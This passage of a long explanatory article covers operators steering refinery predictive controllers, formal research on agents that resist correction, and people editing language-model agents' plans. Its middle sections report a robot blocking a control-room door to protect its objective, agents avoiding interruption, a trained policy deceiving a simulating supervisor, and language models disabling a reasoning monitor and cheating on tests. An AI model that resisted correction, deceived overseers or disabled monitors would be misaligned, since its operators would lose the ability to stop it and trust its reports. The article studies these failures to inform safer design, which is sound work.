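*Multivariable process matrix display and methods regarding same*, a US patent on displays for these controllers, gives typical figures: in each round, the second stage may calculate 60 to 120 future moves for a variable, but the controller applies only one of them.

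Engineers set the weights in the linear program, which represent the profit or cost of each adjustment. Operators mostly steer by changing limits. They can also remove individual variables from the controller or switch the whole controller off.

### A limit that reverses an adjustment

An invented unit with two manipulated variables shows how a new limit can surprise an operator. Let x be the change in the feed rate and y the change in the riser temperature, both measured from their present values. The linear program is:

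$$\text{maximize } x+3y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+y\le 4, \quad y-x\le 2$$

The first limit protects a compressor. The second protects a vessel that gets hotter as the riser temperature rises and cooler as the feed increases. The best solution is x = 1 and y = 3, for a gain of 10, so the controller raises both the feed and the temperature.

The operator then notices a high pressure drop across a downstream column and asks the controller to lower it by at least 1. The feed affects the pressure drop twice as strongly as the temperature does, so the new limit is 2x + y ≤ −1. The best solution is now x = −1 and y = 1, for a gain of 2. The controller cuts the feed instead of raising it, although the operator asked only for a lower pressure drop.

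Even a mild limit can do this. Suppose the operator asks only that the pressure drop not rise, which makes the limit 2x + y ≤ 0. The controller cuts the feed by two-thirds of a unit because this lets it raise the more profitable temperature. The operator might not expect this cut, since the unit already meets the limit.

This is the same kind of reversal as in the two-variable illustration by Elnawawi and colleagues. The column limit also changes how the controller responds to later edits:

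| Limit the operator raises by 1 | Change in feed before the column limit | Change in feed with the column limit at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor | +0.5 | 0 |
| Vessel temperature | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| Column pressure drop | No such limit | +0.33 |

An operator who had learned that easing the compressor limit brings in more feed would now find that easing it has no effect. So experience with a controller is a reliable guide only while the same limits determine its solution.

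Burnaby's engineers saw a real feed cut of this kind in January 2020. For several hours, the controller had sent more and more steam to a column downstream of the cracking unit, to keep the temperature and composition near the bottom of the column within limits. The extra steam caused a surge in the column's pressure drop, and the controller then cut the feed at the front of the plant. The engineers thought the most likely physical cause was a lighter crude oil and a build-up of light gases in the column. Someone who looked only at the feed rate would have had no reason to suspect that column.

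In *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024) conclude that the structure of the controller's solution rarely changes much when operators tighten limits carefully. They studied 48 hours of operation at a cracking unit with a 47-variable controller at the Slovak refinery Slovnaft. In the hour they describe in detail, operators had moved three of the limits constraining the solution, by about 3% or less. Two days at one unit are not enough to establish how often larger moves change the structure substantially.

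### When limits conflict

An operator can also ask for something impossible. Suppose the operator with the column problem is alarmed by the feed cut and forbids the controller from lowering either the feed or the temperature. Then x and y can't be negative, so 2x + y can't be −1, and the linear program is infeasible.

Refinery controllers deal with this by treating some limits as less binding than others. Elnawawi and colleagues explain that the controller never breaks the limits on manipulated variables, because it sets those variables itself. It can break the limits on controlled variables, which engineers rank by importance. If no solution meets every limit, the controller removes low-ranking variables from the problem one at a time until it finds a solution.

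In the example, the controller would drop the column limit and return to x = 1 and y = 3. The pressure drop would then rise by 5, although the operator had asked for it to fall by 1. A controller that heavily penalized violations instead of dropping limits would leave both variables where they are and miss the target by only 1. Vargan and colleagues use penalties of this kind in their model of the Slovnaft controller. Operators can't predict how far a controller will miss a limit it can't meet unless they know which method it uses.

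The ranking also means that the controller can meet a new limit by no longer enforcing a lower-ranked one, on a variable the operator may have had no reason to watch. MAPGEN rejected impossible requests, and its operators often had to guess why, but they knew that the request had failed. A refinery operator sees the new limit take effect and may not notice, among a hundred other variables, that the controller has given up the old one.

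### From tight limits to the off switch

Operators often have good reasons to tighten a limit, a practice engineers call clamping. An instrument may be faulty, or part of the unit may be temporarily unstable. Conditions can take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten to restore the old limit.

Each clamp limits what the controller can adjust. If the operator in the example pins the feed at its present value before adding the column limit, the controller can still raise the temperature by 2, but the gain falls from 10 to 6. If the operator also pins the temperature, the gain is zero, and the controller only holds two fixed values, which much simpler equipment could do.

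In *Switching off*, the consultant Howard Boder describes a refinery that called him in because operators had switched off the optimizer above a cracking unit's controllers and left it off for quite a while. Over time, they had clamped most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of the limits on product quality and safety, which left nothing to optimize. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with these controllers. Every clamp took effect, so in that sense the operators had steered successfully, but together the clamps disabled the system.

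Boder also lists faults in the controllers. The model may no longer match the plant, the weights may be wrong, or the controller may lack a limit that operators care about. Some operators missed the training because they were on leave or usually worked outside the control room. Others prefer to run the unit themselves.

Operators can mistake a predictive controller's correct move for an error. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) describes a paper dryer with two steam supplies and two moisture targets. A disturbance pushes both moisture readings off target, and one steam supply reaches its limit. Two separate controllers would bring one reading back to its target and leave the other well off. A predictive controller lets the first reading fall below its target so that the second can get closer to its own. An operator who is used to separate controllers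 may think it has overreacted. Forbes and colleagues say that operators who don't understand a move may turn the controller off, possibly for the rest of the shift. Others leave everything to the controller and blame it for every problem.

Boder finds that operators tend to switch off the whole controller instead of isolating the faulty part. If the controller is large, this also ends automatic control of parts of the unit that were working well. Several small controllers would let operators keep most of the unit under automatic control, but Forbes and colleagues note that only a single large one can optimize an entire process.

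Engineers disagree about how much operators should be allowed to edit. According to Boder, most plants let operators change limits freely and remove any variable that isn't critical. A few plants lock most limits and let operators change only the essential ones and switch the controller on or off. Operators at those plants can't slowly clamp the controller, and if they switch it off, the engineers have to deal with the underlying problem. But locked limits stop a good operator from finding a better way to run the unit. Boder thinks the right choice depends on the site and its operators.

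### How often controllers are off

Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites two older measurements of the share of time that controllers were running. A Shell survey found an average of 86%, and a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon found 77%. These figures may overstate operators' use of the controllers, because a controller with every limit clamped still counts as running.

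Estimates of outright failure are less reliable. *Oil & Gas Journal* reports that 25% of applications fail within months of startup, and another 40% within about three years if they get too little support and no monitoring. Control Global reports that companies that don't maintain their models turn off about 65% of projects in the second and third years. Since 25 and 40 add to 65, the two estimates may come from the same source. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* says that in some cases fewer than 10% of installed controllers are active or optimized, but this figure describes the worst companies, and McKinsey is a consultancy that promotes improvement projects.

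None of these figures measures how often an operator's edit had the effect the operator wanted. Ranjan and Kaisare (2020) observe in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators* that few studies have tried to measure operators' difficulties. They built a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator, which records every keystroke and mouse movement while a person supervises a predictive controller. Such experiments could show whether people can foresee the result of a new limit. For now, the evidence comes mostly from engineers' experience and a few detailed cases.

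### Displays that explain a choice

Poor displays account for part of the problem. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analyzed what operators need to know. They found that the existing displays spread tables of numbers over several pages and did not support operators well in monitoring, diagnosing or adjusting a controller. One table showed how strongly each manipulated variable affected each controlled variable, but according to the patent on displays, generally only engineers used it often.

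That table can also mislead because it leaves out the limits. In the invented unit, it would correctly show that a higher feed raises the compressor's load, but not that easing the compressor limit no longer affects the feed. Engineers can recalculate the table for the limits that currently determine the solution, a step they call partial pivoting. Elnawawi and colleagues warn that an entry may then change sign or become zero.

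Guerlain and colleagues designed a new display, which the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* use as a case study. The display has a small gauge for each variable, showing its present value, the operator's limits and the engineers' wider limits. A symbol shows whether the controller is maximizing or minimizing the variable. The notes also recommend "what-if" trials, which let an operator preview a change. In the example, a trial of the column limit would have shown the feed cut before it happened. Industry contacts told Elnawawi and colleagues that companies had not adopted the new display as widely as expected.

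Elnawawi and colleagues propose a colored map with one row for each variable and time running from left to right. The colors show when a variable was free, when it was at a limit and when the controller had stopped enforcing its limit. For the Burnaby feed cut, removing the rows that never changed color reduced 108 variables to about 30. The engineer still needed to know the plant to find the cause among them. Plant engineers commented informally on the map, but nobody has formally tested whether it helps.

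Slovnaft uses a tool from Vargan and colleagues that looks for forgotten clamps. It compares the operators' limits with those in the design documents, estimates how much profit each difference costs and lists the limits to restore, most expensive first. During the two days the researchers studied, operators restored one of the three tightened limits themselves after 12 hours. The tool can't detect whether an operator still has a good reason for a clamp, so someone has to ask the operator before restoring the limit.

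Training seems to help too. Saudi Aramco maintains more than 100 predictive controllers. Forbes and colleagues, some of whom work there, report clearly better use of the controllers at sites where operators take a basic course and talk regularly with engineers. Those sites may also be better run and maintain their controllers better, so training may not explain all of the difference.

### What takes over when the controller is off

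Operators can switch off a predictive controller because a simpler layer of control lies underneath it. Hundreds of small controllers each hold one flow, temperature or pressure at a set value, and the predictive controller mostly works by changing those values. When it is off, the small controllers keep running and the operator sets the values by hand. Like the Nav2 controller, the predictive controller cannot prevent operators from switching it off, because it plans only changes to the plant.

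Switching the controller off is still risky when the plant is behaving abnormally. For *Plant + Control System + Human*, Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) visited more than five refineries and found that operators typically turned advanced control off in abnormal situations. Because the controller had been running the unit close to its limits, where profit is highest, the operator takes over with little room for error.

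The simpler layer can also do the wrong thing. One of its small controllers holds the riser temperature steady by adding hot catalyst whenever the temperature drops, a design that assumes a constant air supply. In a case Krebsbach and Musliner studied, a faulty blower halved the air supply and the riser cooled. Adding catalyst would have cooled it further, so the plant's official procedure was to set the target temperature abnormally low to keep the controller from adding any. The operator had to enter a target that nobody wanted, much as Perseverance's operators label observations "optional" to get around a mistaken power model.

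## When a planner has a reason to protect its objective

A refinery controller leaves its off switch alone because its model contains neither the switch nor the person who uses it. The hospital robot that blocked the control room door had both in its model, and it gained seven deliveries by keeping its objective. Several formal studies since 2016 identify which designs would lead an agent to block the door. In these studies, only some planners and only some trained policies resist correction.

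### Three ways to score the same future

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question on a small grid, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

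The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the diamond weight should be +1 and the rock weight −1. But the agent starts with a mistaken objective that rewards rocks instead. If it steps on the user's square, the user corrects both weights. Each of two other squares flips one weight between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. The agent can therefore accept a correction, avoid it, or change the objective on its own.

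A standard reinforcement-learning agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, calculating each one with the weights in force when that reward arrives. It does best by setting both weights to +1 and collecting everything.

The other two agents score the whole future with their present weights, so they gain nothing by inflating later rewards. They differ in what they assume about their later choices. One predicts that it will gather diamonds after a correction, which scores lower by its present weights, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks. The other plans as if it would keep choosing by its present weights whatever happens, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It takes the ordinary route past the user's square, and the user corrects it.

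| Agent | Weights it scores later steps with | Weights it expects to act on later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Later ones | Later ones | Sets both to +1, collects rocks and diamonds |
| Considers the change | Present ones | Later ones | Avoids the user, gathers rocks |
| Ignores the change | Present ones | Present ones | Passes the user, gathers diamonds |

The same difference determines whether the hospital robot blocks the door. It blocked the door because its plan accounted for the switch to linen at noon. If it plans without accounting for the switch, it predicts 12 medicine deliveries by 4 p.m. with the door open and 11 with it blocked, so it leaves the door open. At noon the operator makes the switch, and the robot's next plan is for linen.

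Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their goals assumes an agent that considers possible changes to its objective when it plans. But an agent that ignores them mispredicts its own behavior when its objective changes. It may push rocks into the goal area in the morning and have to push them out again in the afternoon. It also won't protect its objective from accidents, such as somebody leaning on the keyboard. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether such accidents matter more than the user's ability to change the objective.

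An agent can also plan for corrections without resisting them if it treats the right objective as something to learn, as in the off-switch game. On the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible. But it may disregard a correction it wrongly judges uninformative, and it might interrogate the user to learn faster.

### Three assumptions behind the result

Everitt and colleagues derived these results from diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. If no chain of arrows runs from an agent's action through its future objective to its score, the agent can't gain by influencing that objective. The diagrams leave out some arrows by assumption:

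1. The objective is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
2. The objective carries no information about how the world will respond to an action.
3. The objective scores the state of the world and takes no account of which objective the agent has at the time.

If people or other machines can read an agent's objective, the agent may gain by changing that objective to convince them that it will cooperate. Suppose the hospital's elevator gives priority to robots whose settings put a high weight on emergencies. The robot could then move around the hospital faster by raising that weight, even if it ignores how the change would affect its own later choices.

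If the second assumption fails, an agent that considers changes may alter its objective because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. An agent that ignores changes doesn't have this problem, since it plans as if it would never observe its later objectives.

The third assumption fails if the objective refers to itself. If a designer adds a point for every hour the robot keeps its present settings, the robot has a direct reason to block the door. Adding a point for every correction would give it a reason to provoke corrections, much like the excessive shutdown rewards that Soares and colleagues analyzed.

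### Why ordinary planners ignore the change

Model-predictive controllers are among the agents that plan without considering that their objective might change. The solver chooses all H actions using the same objective weights θ for every step, and the calculation doesn't include an operator who might edit θ partway through. Engineers chose this design because it is easier to program, not because it is safer. An agent that considers the change has to predict its future objectives and work out what it would do under each.

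A learned world model could undo this without anyone intending it. Suppose the hospital robot learns its model from years of records in which operators often switch robots to linen at noon. If the model predicts only the next moment from the robot's next movement, the planner still plans as if it will choose all the later movements itself. If the model predicts the whole afternoon at once, its predictions will include the switch, just as the two-step model in the LoCA experiments included the old policy's second action. It will predict few medicine deliveries when the door is open, so the planner will block the door. A final value V learned from the same records could have the same effect, because it would be low whenever an operator was about to switch the robot.

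A planner that ignores changes to its objective could still have a reason to keep people away from the robot's power switch. A robot without power doesn't move, whatever its program commands, so even a model that predicts one moment at a time would learn to predict fewer deliveries when someone is at the switch.

A planner has these incentives only if its model predicts what people will do and its horizon, or its final value, covers the results. Developers have good reasons to want both, since a robot that works among people has to predict their actions.

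Avoiding a correction isn't always bad. If a refinery controller learned from plant records that operators restrict the feed whenever a column's pressure drop gets too high, it would keep the pressure drop low, which is what the operators want. Avoiding the correction becomes a problem if the controller can lower the reading without lowering the pressure drop itself.

### Planning in a world where the terminal doesn't count

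A designer can also remove the incentive by deliberately making the planner's model wrong in a specific way. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) calls this counterfactual planning. Its example is a very capable agent that makes paperclips and has an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function while it runs.

At each step, the agent can either make 10 paperclips, worth 10 points, or use its machinery to enter a new function at the terminal. The new function gives 10^10000 points at every step, whatever happens.

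The first version of the agent scores each future step with the function it expects the terminal to hold at that step. The second version scores every future step with the function that the terminal holds now. Over two steps, without discounting, the scores are:

| First action | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | At most 20 | At most 20 |
| Rewrite the function | 10^10000 | At most 10 |

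The first version rewrites its function. If people stand in the way, it fights them even with only a 1% chance of winning, because the attempt is still worth 10^9998 points on average. The second version would lose a step of production by rewriting its function and gain nothing, so it makes paperclips. When people enter a new function, it uses that function the next time it plans. It is therefore another agent that does not plan around the change.

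Planners have an advantage here because a designer can edit their world model separately. Holtman notes that engineers could build all the paper's counterfactual planners by modifying existing agents that plan with learned models. Training a model-free agent to behave the same way could take impractically long, although some designs, such as one with a stop button, are easy to adapt.

### What counterfactual planning leaves open

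The second agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it still has a reason to turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping scrap and spare parts near the factory, where they are easier to obtain. This works as long as the agent's model correctly estimates how hard each source is to obtain.

Another of Holtman's agents has a stop button that works in the real world but has no effect in the world the agent plans in, so the agent has no direct reason to guard it. However, the agent may consider threatening people to make them help with the paperclips, and its model may predict that threats work better if it first blocks their way to the button. The people in charge would have to watch for attempts to block them and press the button first. If the model predicts that they would always press it in time, the agent has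 no reason to try.

The false model can also mislead the agent about people. The terminal agent plans in a modeled world where people find that their terminal doesn't work. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, people respond to this by attacking the agent. The real agent might then prepare for an attack that real people have no reason to make, because their terminal works.

Stopping an agent may also fail to stop a helper it has built, because the helper would serve the original objective and probably have no stop button of its own. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved.

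All these failures come from the rest of the agent's model, which still contains people, metal and machines. Removing one influence from the model removes only one of the agent's reasons to interfere with that influence. Designers have to look for the indirect reasons that remain, and there are more of these when the model covers more.

### Trained policies that learn from interruptions

Training can teach a policy to avoid operators even if the policy never predicts what they will do. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring travel time. A robot that learns from this experience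 may stay indoors, even though its owner would rather have it outside in dry weather.

Whether it learns this depends on a small detail of the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both store a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. After each step, they move that value toward a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

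Here r is the reward, γ the discount and s′ the next situation. Q-learning assumes that the robot will take the best action in s′. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, even if a person forced it. With no discount, Q-learning values going outside at 1, because carrying a box is the best action there, so the robot goes out. Sarsa averages over the boxes and the shutdowns and values going outside at 0.5, so the robot stays in and sorts.

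Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property if the interruptions leave it enough chances to explore. Sarsa gets the property if its target uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. They also showed how to make an ideal planner safely interruptible, even one that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so unlimited foresight doesn't have to make an agent resist interruptions.

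It was unclear whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly toward higher reward. Another limitation is that an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it can't prepare for an interruption it knows about, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. The hospital robot has the same problem if it ignores the noon switch, since it may be halfway to a ward with medicine when the switch comes.

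### Avoiding the off switch or avoiding the whisky

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the analysis to any case where the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose. They compared Q-learning, the two kinds of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and moves toward those that get the most reward.

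In one test, an off switch may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables the switch. In another, a bottle of whisky is in the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later movements random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using its own policy's next action | No | Yes |
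| Sarsa, using the action really taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm both left the switch alone and avoided the whisky. Each algorithm treats an operator's interruption and the effects of whisky as the same kind of event, in which something replaces the chosen action. An algorithm that ignores such events leaves the switch alone but also fails to avoid damaging itself.

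Designers can sometimes separate corrections from damage by choosing which actions to record. If they record the move the drunk agent chose instead of the one it made, drunkenness looks like part of the environment, and a Q-learning agent learns to avoid it. They can still treat interruptions as replaced actions. But they have to decide in advance which events are corrections and which are damage.

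A third test gave the agents a way to deceive their supervisor. An agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and it can cheat in either one for an extra point. Doing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Before the agent acts for real, the supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy cheats in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

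Q-learning and the first kind of Sarsa chose the real task, cheated everywhere, and lost 3 points each time the supervisor caught them. The other kind of Sarsa chose the simulation and cheated there. The evolution strategy produced a policy that behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated on the real task, which earned the full 3 points. Langlois and Everitt got the same four policies in each of 100 training runs.

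The policy that deceived the supervisor had no world model, no planner and no representation of a supervisor. Training found it because it earned the most reward. This is strong evidence that an agent doesn't need to plan to evade oversight, although the environment had only three states and the deception was easy to find. Langlois and Everitt call the two agents that the supervisor kept catching arguably the best of the four, because their failures showed people that the reward was wrong.

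Once training ends, a fixed policy can't learn new ways to avoid its operator, but it keeps the ones it learned until somebody retrains it.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

These algorithms ignore interruptions as a side effect of how they learn. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead changes the objective, so that even an agent that pursues its reward perfectly has a reason to accept corrections. The method has three steps:

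1. Let the agent refuse any correction at no cost, so that each choice consists of an action and a decision to accept or refuse.
2. Estimate how much each action would earn under the original objective if the agent refused all corrections.
3. Pay the agent that estimate as soon as it chooses, plus a small bonus δ if it chose to accept, and have it maximize only this immediate payment.

In symbols, the new reward is

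$$R_C(s,a)=Q(s,a,\text{refuse})+\delta\cdot[\text{accept}]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the agent accepts corrections and 0 if it refuses them.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a target, and there is a 90% chance that somebody will ask it to shut down on the way. It can press a button that blocks such requests, but the detour costs a point. With a bonus of 0.5, its choices score as follows:

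| Choice | Original objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight and accept | 1 | 10.5 |
| Press the button and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button and accept | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original objective, the robot goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If its designers forbid refusal, it presses the button. Under the new objective, it goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown.

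The bonus works at any size above zero because the agent gets it for being willing to accept, whether or not anyone asks. This differs from the shutdown reward that Soares and colleagues analyzed.

Hudson tested the method on a grid like this one, with a second shutdown signal from a source that the agent was supposed to block. With only the legitimate signal active, the transformed agent shut down in 92% of 64 training runs, which is about the maximum possible because the signal appeared about 90% of the time. An ordinary agent accepted shutdown in 8% of runs. In 80% of runs, an agent that couldn't refuse shutdown pressed the button that disabled the signal, which confirms that simply banning refusal moves the resistance elsewhere.

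In a second test, the agents picked fruit, and picking certain pieces triggered a change of objective. The transformed agent accepted the change in 95% to 98% of cases. An agent that got a large reward for each change accepted almost as often when fruit was plentiful, but its rate fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

A test with three language models is harder to interpret. Hudson asked the models to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning. When told how to disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. With the transformed goal in the prompt, the figure fell to 1%. But that prompt included a direct instruction to act as if they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop may show only that they followed it. They also cheated about as often as before. An agent that accepts correction can still behave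 badly, but people can stop it when it does.

The method depends on training to produce good estimates of the reward each action would earn after a refusal. It doesn't discourage an agent from blocking corrections when doing so loses no reward, so Hudson advises designers to make interference reduce the agent's reward at least slightly. The transformed agent also acts as if it would refuse corrections, so, like every agent that ignores a coming change, it doesn't prepare for the ones it will accept.

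### What an operator would need to check

Knowing whether an agent plans is therefore not enough to predict whether it will resist correction. With a planner, an operator also needs to know whether the world model or the final value includes the effects of people's corrections, and how far ahead the planner looks. With a trained policy, the operator needs to know whether people interrupted it during training and how the learning algorithm counted those interruptions. A planner is easier to repair if engineers can find the operator's influence in its model and remove it, because the next plan will reflect the change. This is simple in a hand-written model, but in a learned model made of unlabelled numbers, finding that influence may be as hard as finding a learned habit of evasion in a policy.

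## Language-model agents: instructions, editable plans and resistance to stopping

A language-model agent runs a language model in a loop. The model reads the user's request and a record of the work so far, then writes the next action, such as a web search or a command. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The model's parameters usually stay the same during use, so in that sense the agent is a trained fixed policy. But it can also write a plan, revise it when a step fails, and take a new instruction halfway through, as a replanning agent does.

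A language-model agent's objective and constraints are sentences in the model's input, and the model's training determines how much each one affects the agent's plans. The agent lacks two parts that made other planners easy to edit, a cost function in a file and a solver that rules out every plan that breaks a constraint.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks such an agent to restock a ward. It writes a three-step plan: list what is running low, compare suppliers, place the orders. The pharmacist wants to see the orders before they go out, and there are three ways to arrange this:

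- Give an instruction, such as "show me the orders first". It can take effect at the model's next step, provided the model follows it and still does so fifty steps later.
- Edit the written plan by adding a step that waits for approval. The pharmacist can see where the pause will come, and the change affects only this job.
- Have the developer retrain the model to ask before any purchase. This takes far longer and changes the agent for everybody, including people who don't want to be asked.

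Users can rarely retrain a model, so in practice they steer it with instructions and editable plans. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers already work on plans with their agents, set limits in advance, watch the agents work and check the output.

### Does editing the plan improve the result?

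The largest experiment on this question, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), had mixed results. Its 248 participants supervised an assistant on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The assistant wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the actions one by one, some could do both, and the rest could only watch. Three of the original plans were correct and three had flaws.

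| Task | Plan rating (out of 5) before editing | After editing | Correct results, watching only | Correct results, editing and correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |

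Editing improved only the currency plan. That plan put two exchanges into one step, but the assistant performed only one action per step, so it always missed one. Users could fix this by splitting the step, but most did not. Editing made each of the three correct plans worse on average. Across the six tasks, people who could edit the plan and correct the actions got 56% of results right, compared with 54% for people who only watched, and the difference was not significant.

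Users were also poor at spotting the flawed plans. In the groups that could not edit, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each one. The plans looked right because they were neatly organized and mentioned most of what the task required. Being able to edit a plan did not make people better at judging it. One participant reported mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine", although a couple clearly needed changes.

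The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A better model would write fewer flawed plans, so users would have fewer mistakes to fix and more good plans that their edits could make worse.

Better editing tools may not solve the problem. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 people at an industrial research lab to repair plans drawn as diagrams, with a box for each step. In one session, participants could rewrite the whole plan by giving feedback in words, or change boxes and arrows by hand. In the other, they could also ask the model to revise only a selected part, and merge or split steps automatically. The extra tools made editing feel easier, but the finished plans were slightly worse. As participants tired, they checked less and accepted results that looked plausible.

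The same project measured how well a language model carries out a correction. In 1,150 tests, the researchers damaged correct plans in known ways and gave the model written instructions for undoing the damage. On the arithmetic problems, the repaired plans gave the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan and about 55% when it rewrote only the selected part. Rewriting only the selected part left every other step unchanged, while rewriting the whole plan changed up to about 3% of the steps that should have stayed the same.

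A language model has to see the whole plan to adjust steps beyond the selected ones, but then it may change a step nobody mentioned. Participants compared asking for a complete rewrite to rolling dice. MAPGEN's operators did not face this trade-off in the same form, because the planner moved other activities only as far as an edit required.

### Catching errors and adding preferences

All six tasks in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment had a correct outcome that the researchers knew in advance, but much of the value of editing may come from letting people add preferences the agent could not have known. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent from Microsoft that shows its plan and waits for the user to accept, edit or regenerate it. Of 12 people who tried it on tasks such as ordering a pizza, seven edited plans before the agent started, usually to add personal preferences, which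 they found easy to put into words. MAPGEN's operators likewise used edits to express preferences that nobody had written into the planner.

People also feel more in control when they can change a plan partway through. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for literature research whose plan sits in the user's document. The user can run one step, correct its output, rewrite the next step or take that step over. Sixteen researchers used it for one task and an ordinary chat window for another, with the same model behind both. On a five-point scale, their median rating for ease of steering was 4 with the editable plan and 3 with the chat, and nobody rated the plan lower than the chat. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps and added 12. They spent 34% of the session passively reading output when using the plan, compared with 54% when using the chat.

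However, they did not rate the results as more useful. The chat version had neither a written plan nor directly editable output, so the experiment can't show which of these features gave people the feeling of control. It also didn't measure whether the final answers were correct.

*Magentic-UI* reports a large gain in correct answers, but editing alone can't explain it. On 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, the agent got 30.3% right by itself and 51.9% with a simulated user, played by a second language model. The simulated user had notes on each question, including a plan written by a person. It commented on the agent's plan, helped when the agent got stuck, and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. The result shows that a well-informed helper is valuable. Real users often have less information about how to do a task than the simulated user had, which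 is why they delegate it.

People may overlook flaws in plans, but checking the finished work is hard too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty programs. When a fault passed the automatic checks, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. In most of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing a program visibly fail helped only briefly. Participants caught half of the hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. A plan is at least shorter than the work it leads to, and an error found there is easier to fix.

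### Two drives on Mars

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had much better conditions for checking a plan when they let a language model propose routes for the Perseverance rover. According to JPL, the rover drove 210 meters on December 8, 2025 and 246 meters on December 10 along waypoints chosen by generative AI. Human drivers normally choose the waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up its next instructions, and usually place them no more than 100 meters apart.

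The model, Anthropic's Claude, studied orbital images and ground-slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model joined ten-meter segments into a route, then criticized and revised its work. It then wrote the drive commands in the rover's command language.

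Engineers ran these commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending anything to Mars. They also made small changes, such as adjusting the route where it passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, because they had pictures taken from the ground that the model did not have.

The trained model, Claude, produced a list of waypoints on a map, which people could inspect, simulate and correct one point at a time. They didn't have to retrain Claude or find the part of it that had misjudged the corridor. Once they had approved the list, Claude had no further part in the drive. The rover followed the waypoints and used its own navigation software to avoid obstacles between them. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a reconstruction that human drivers use to see why that software chose one path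 over another.

This is a good demonstration that a fixed network can be steered through its plans, but it covers only two drives and benefited from conditions most users lack. A waypoint is unambiguous, unlike a plan step such as "compare suppliers". The reviewers were experts with an excellent simulator, and they risked losing a rover if they made a mistake. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate the method will halve route-planning time, which could leave them more time for review.

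### Does the written plan govern the action?

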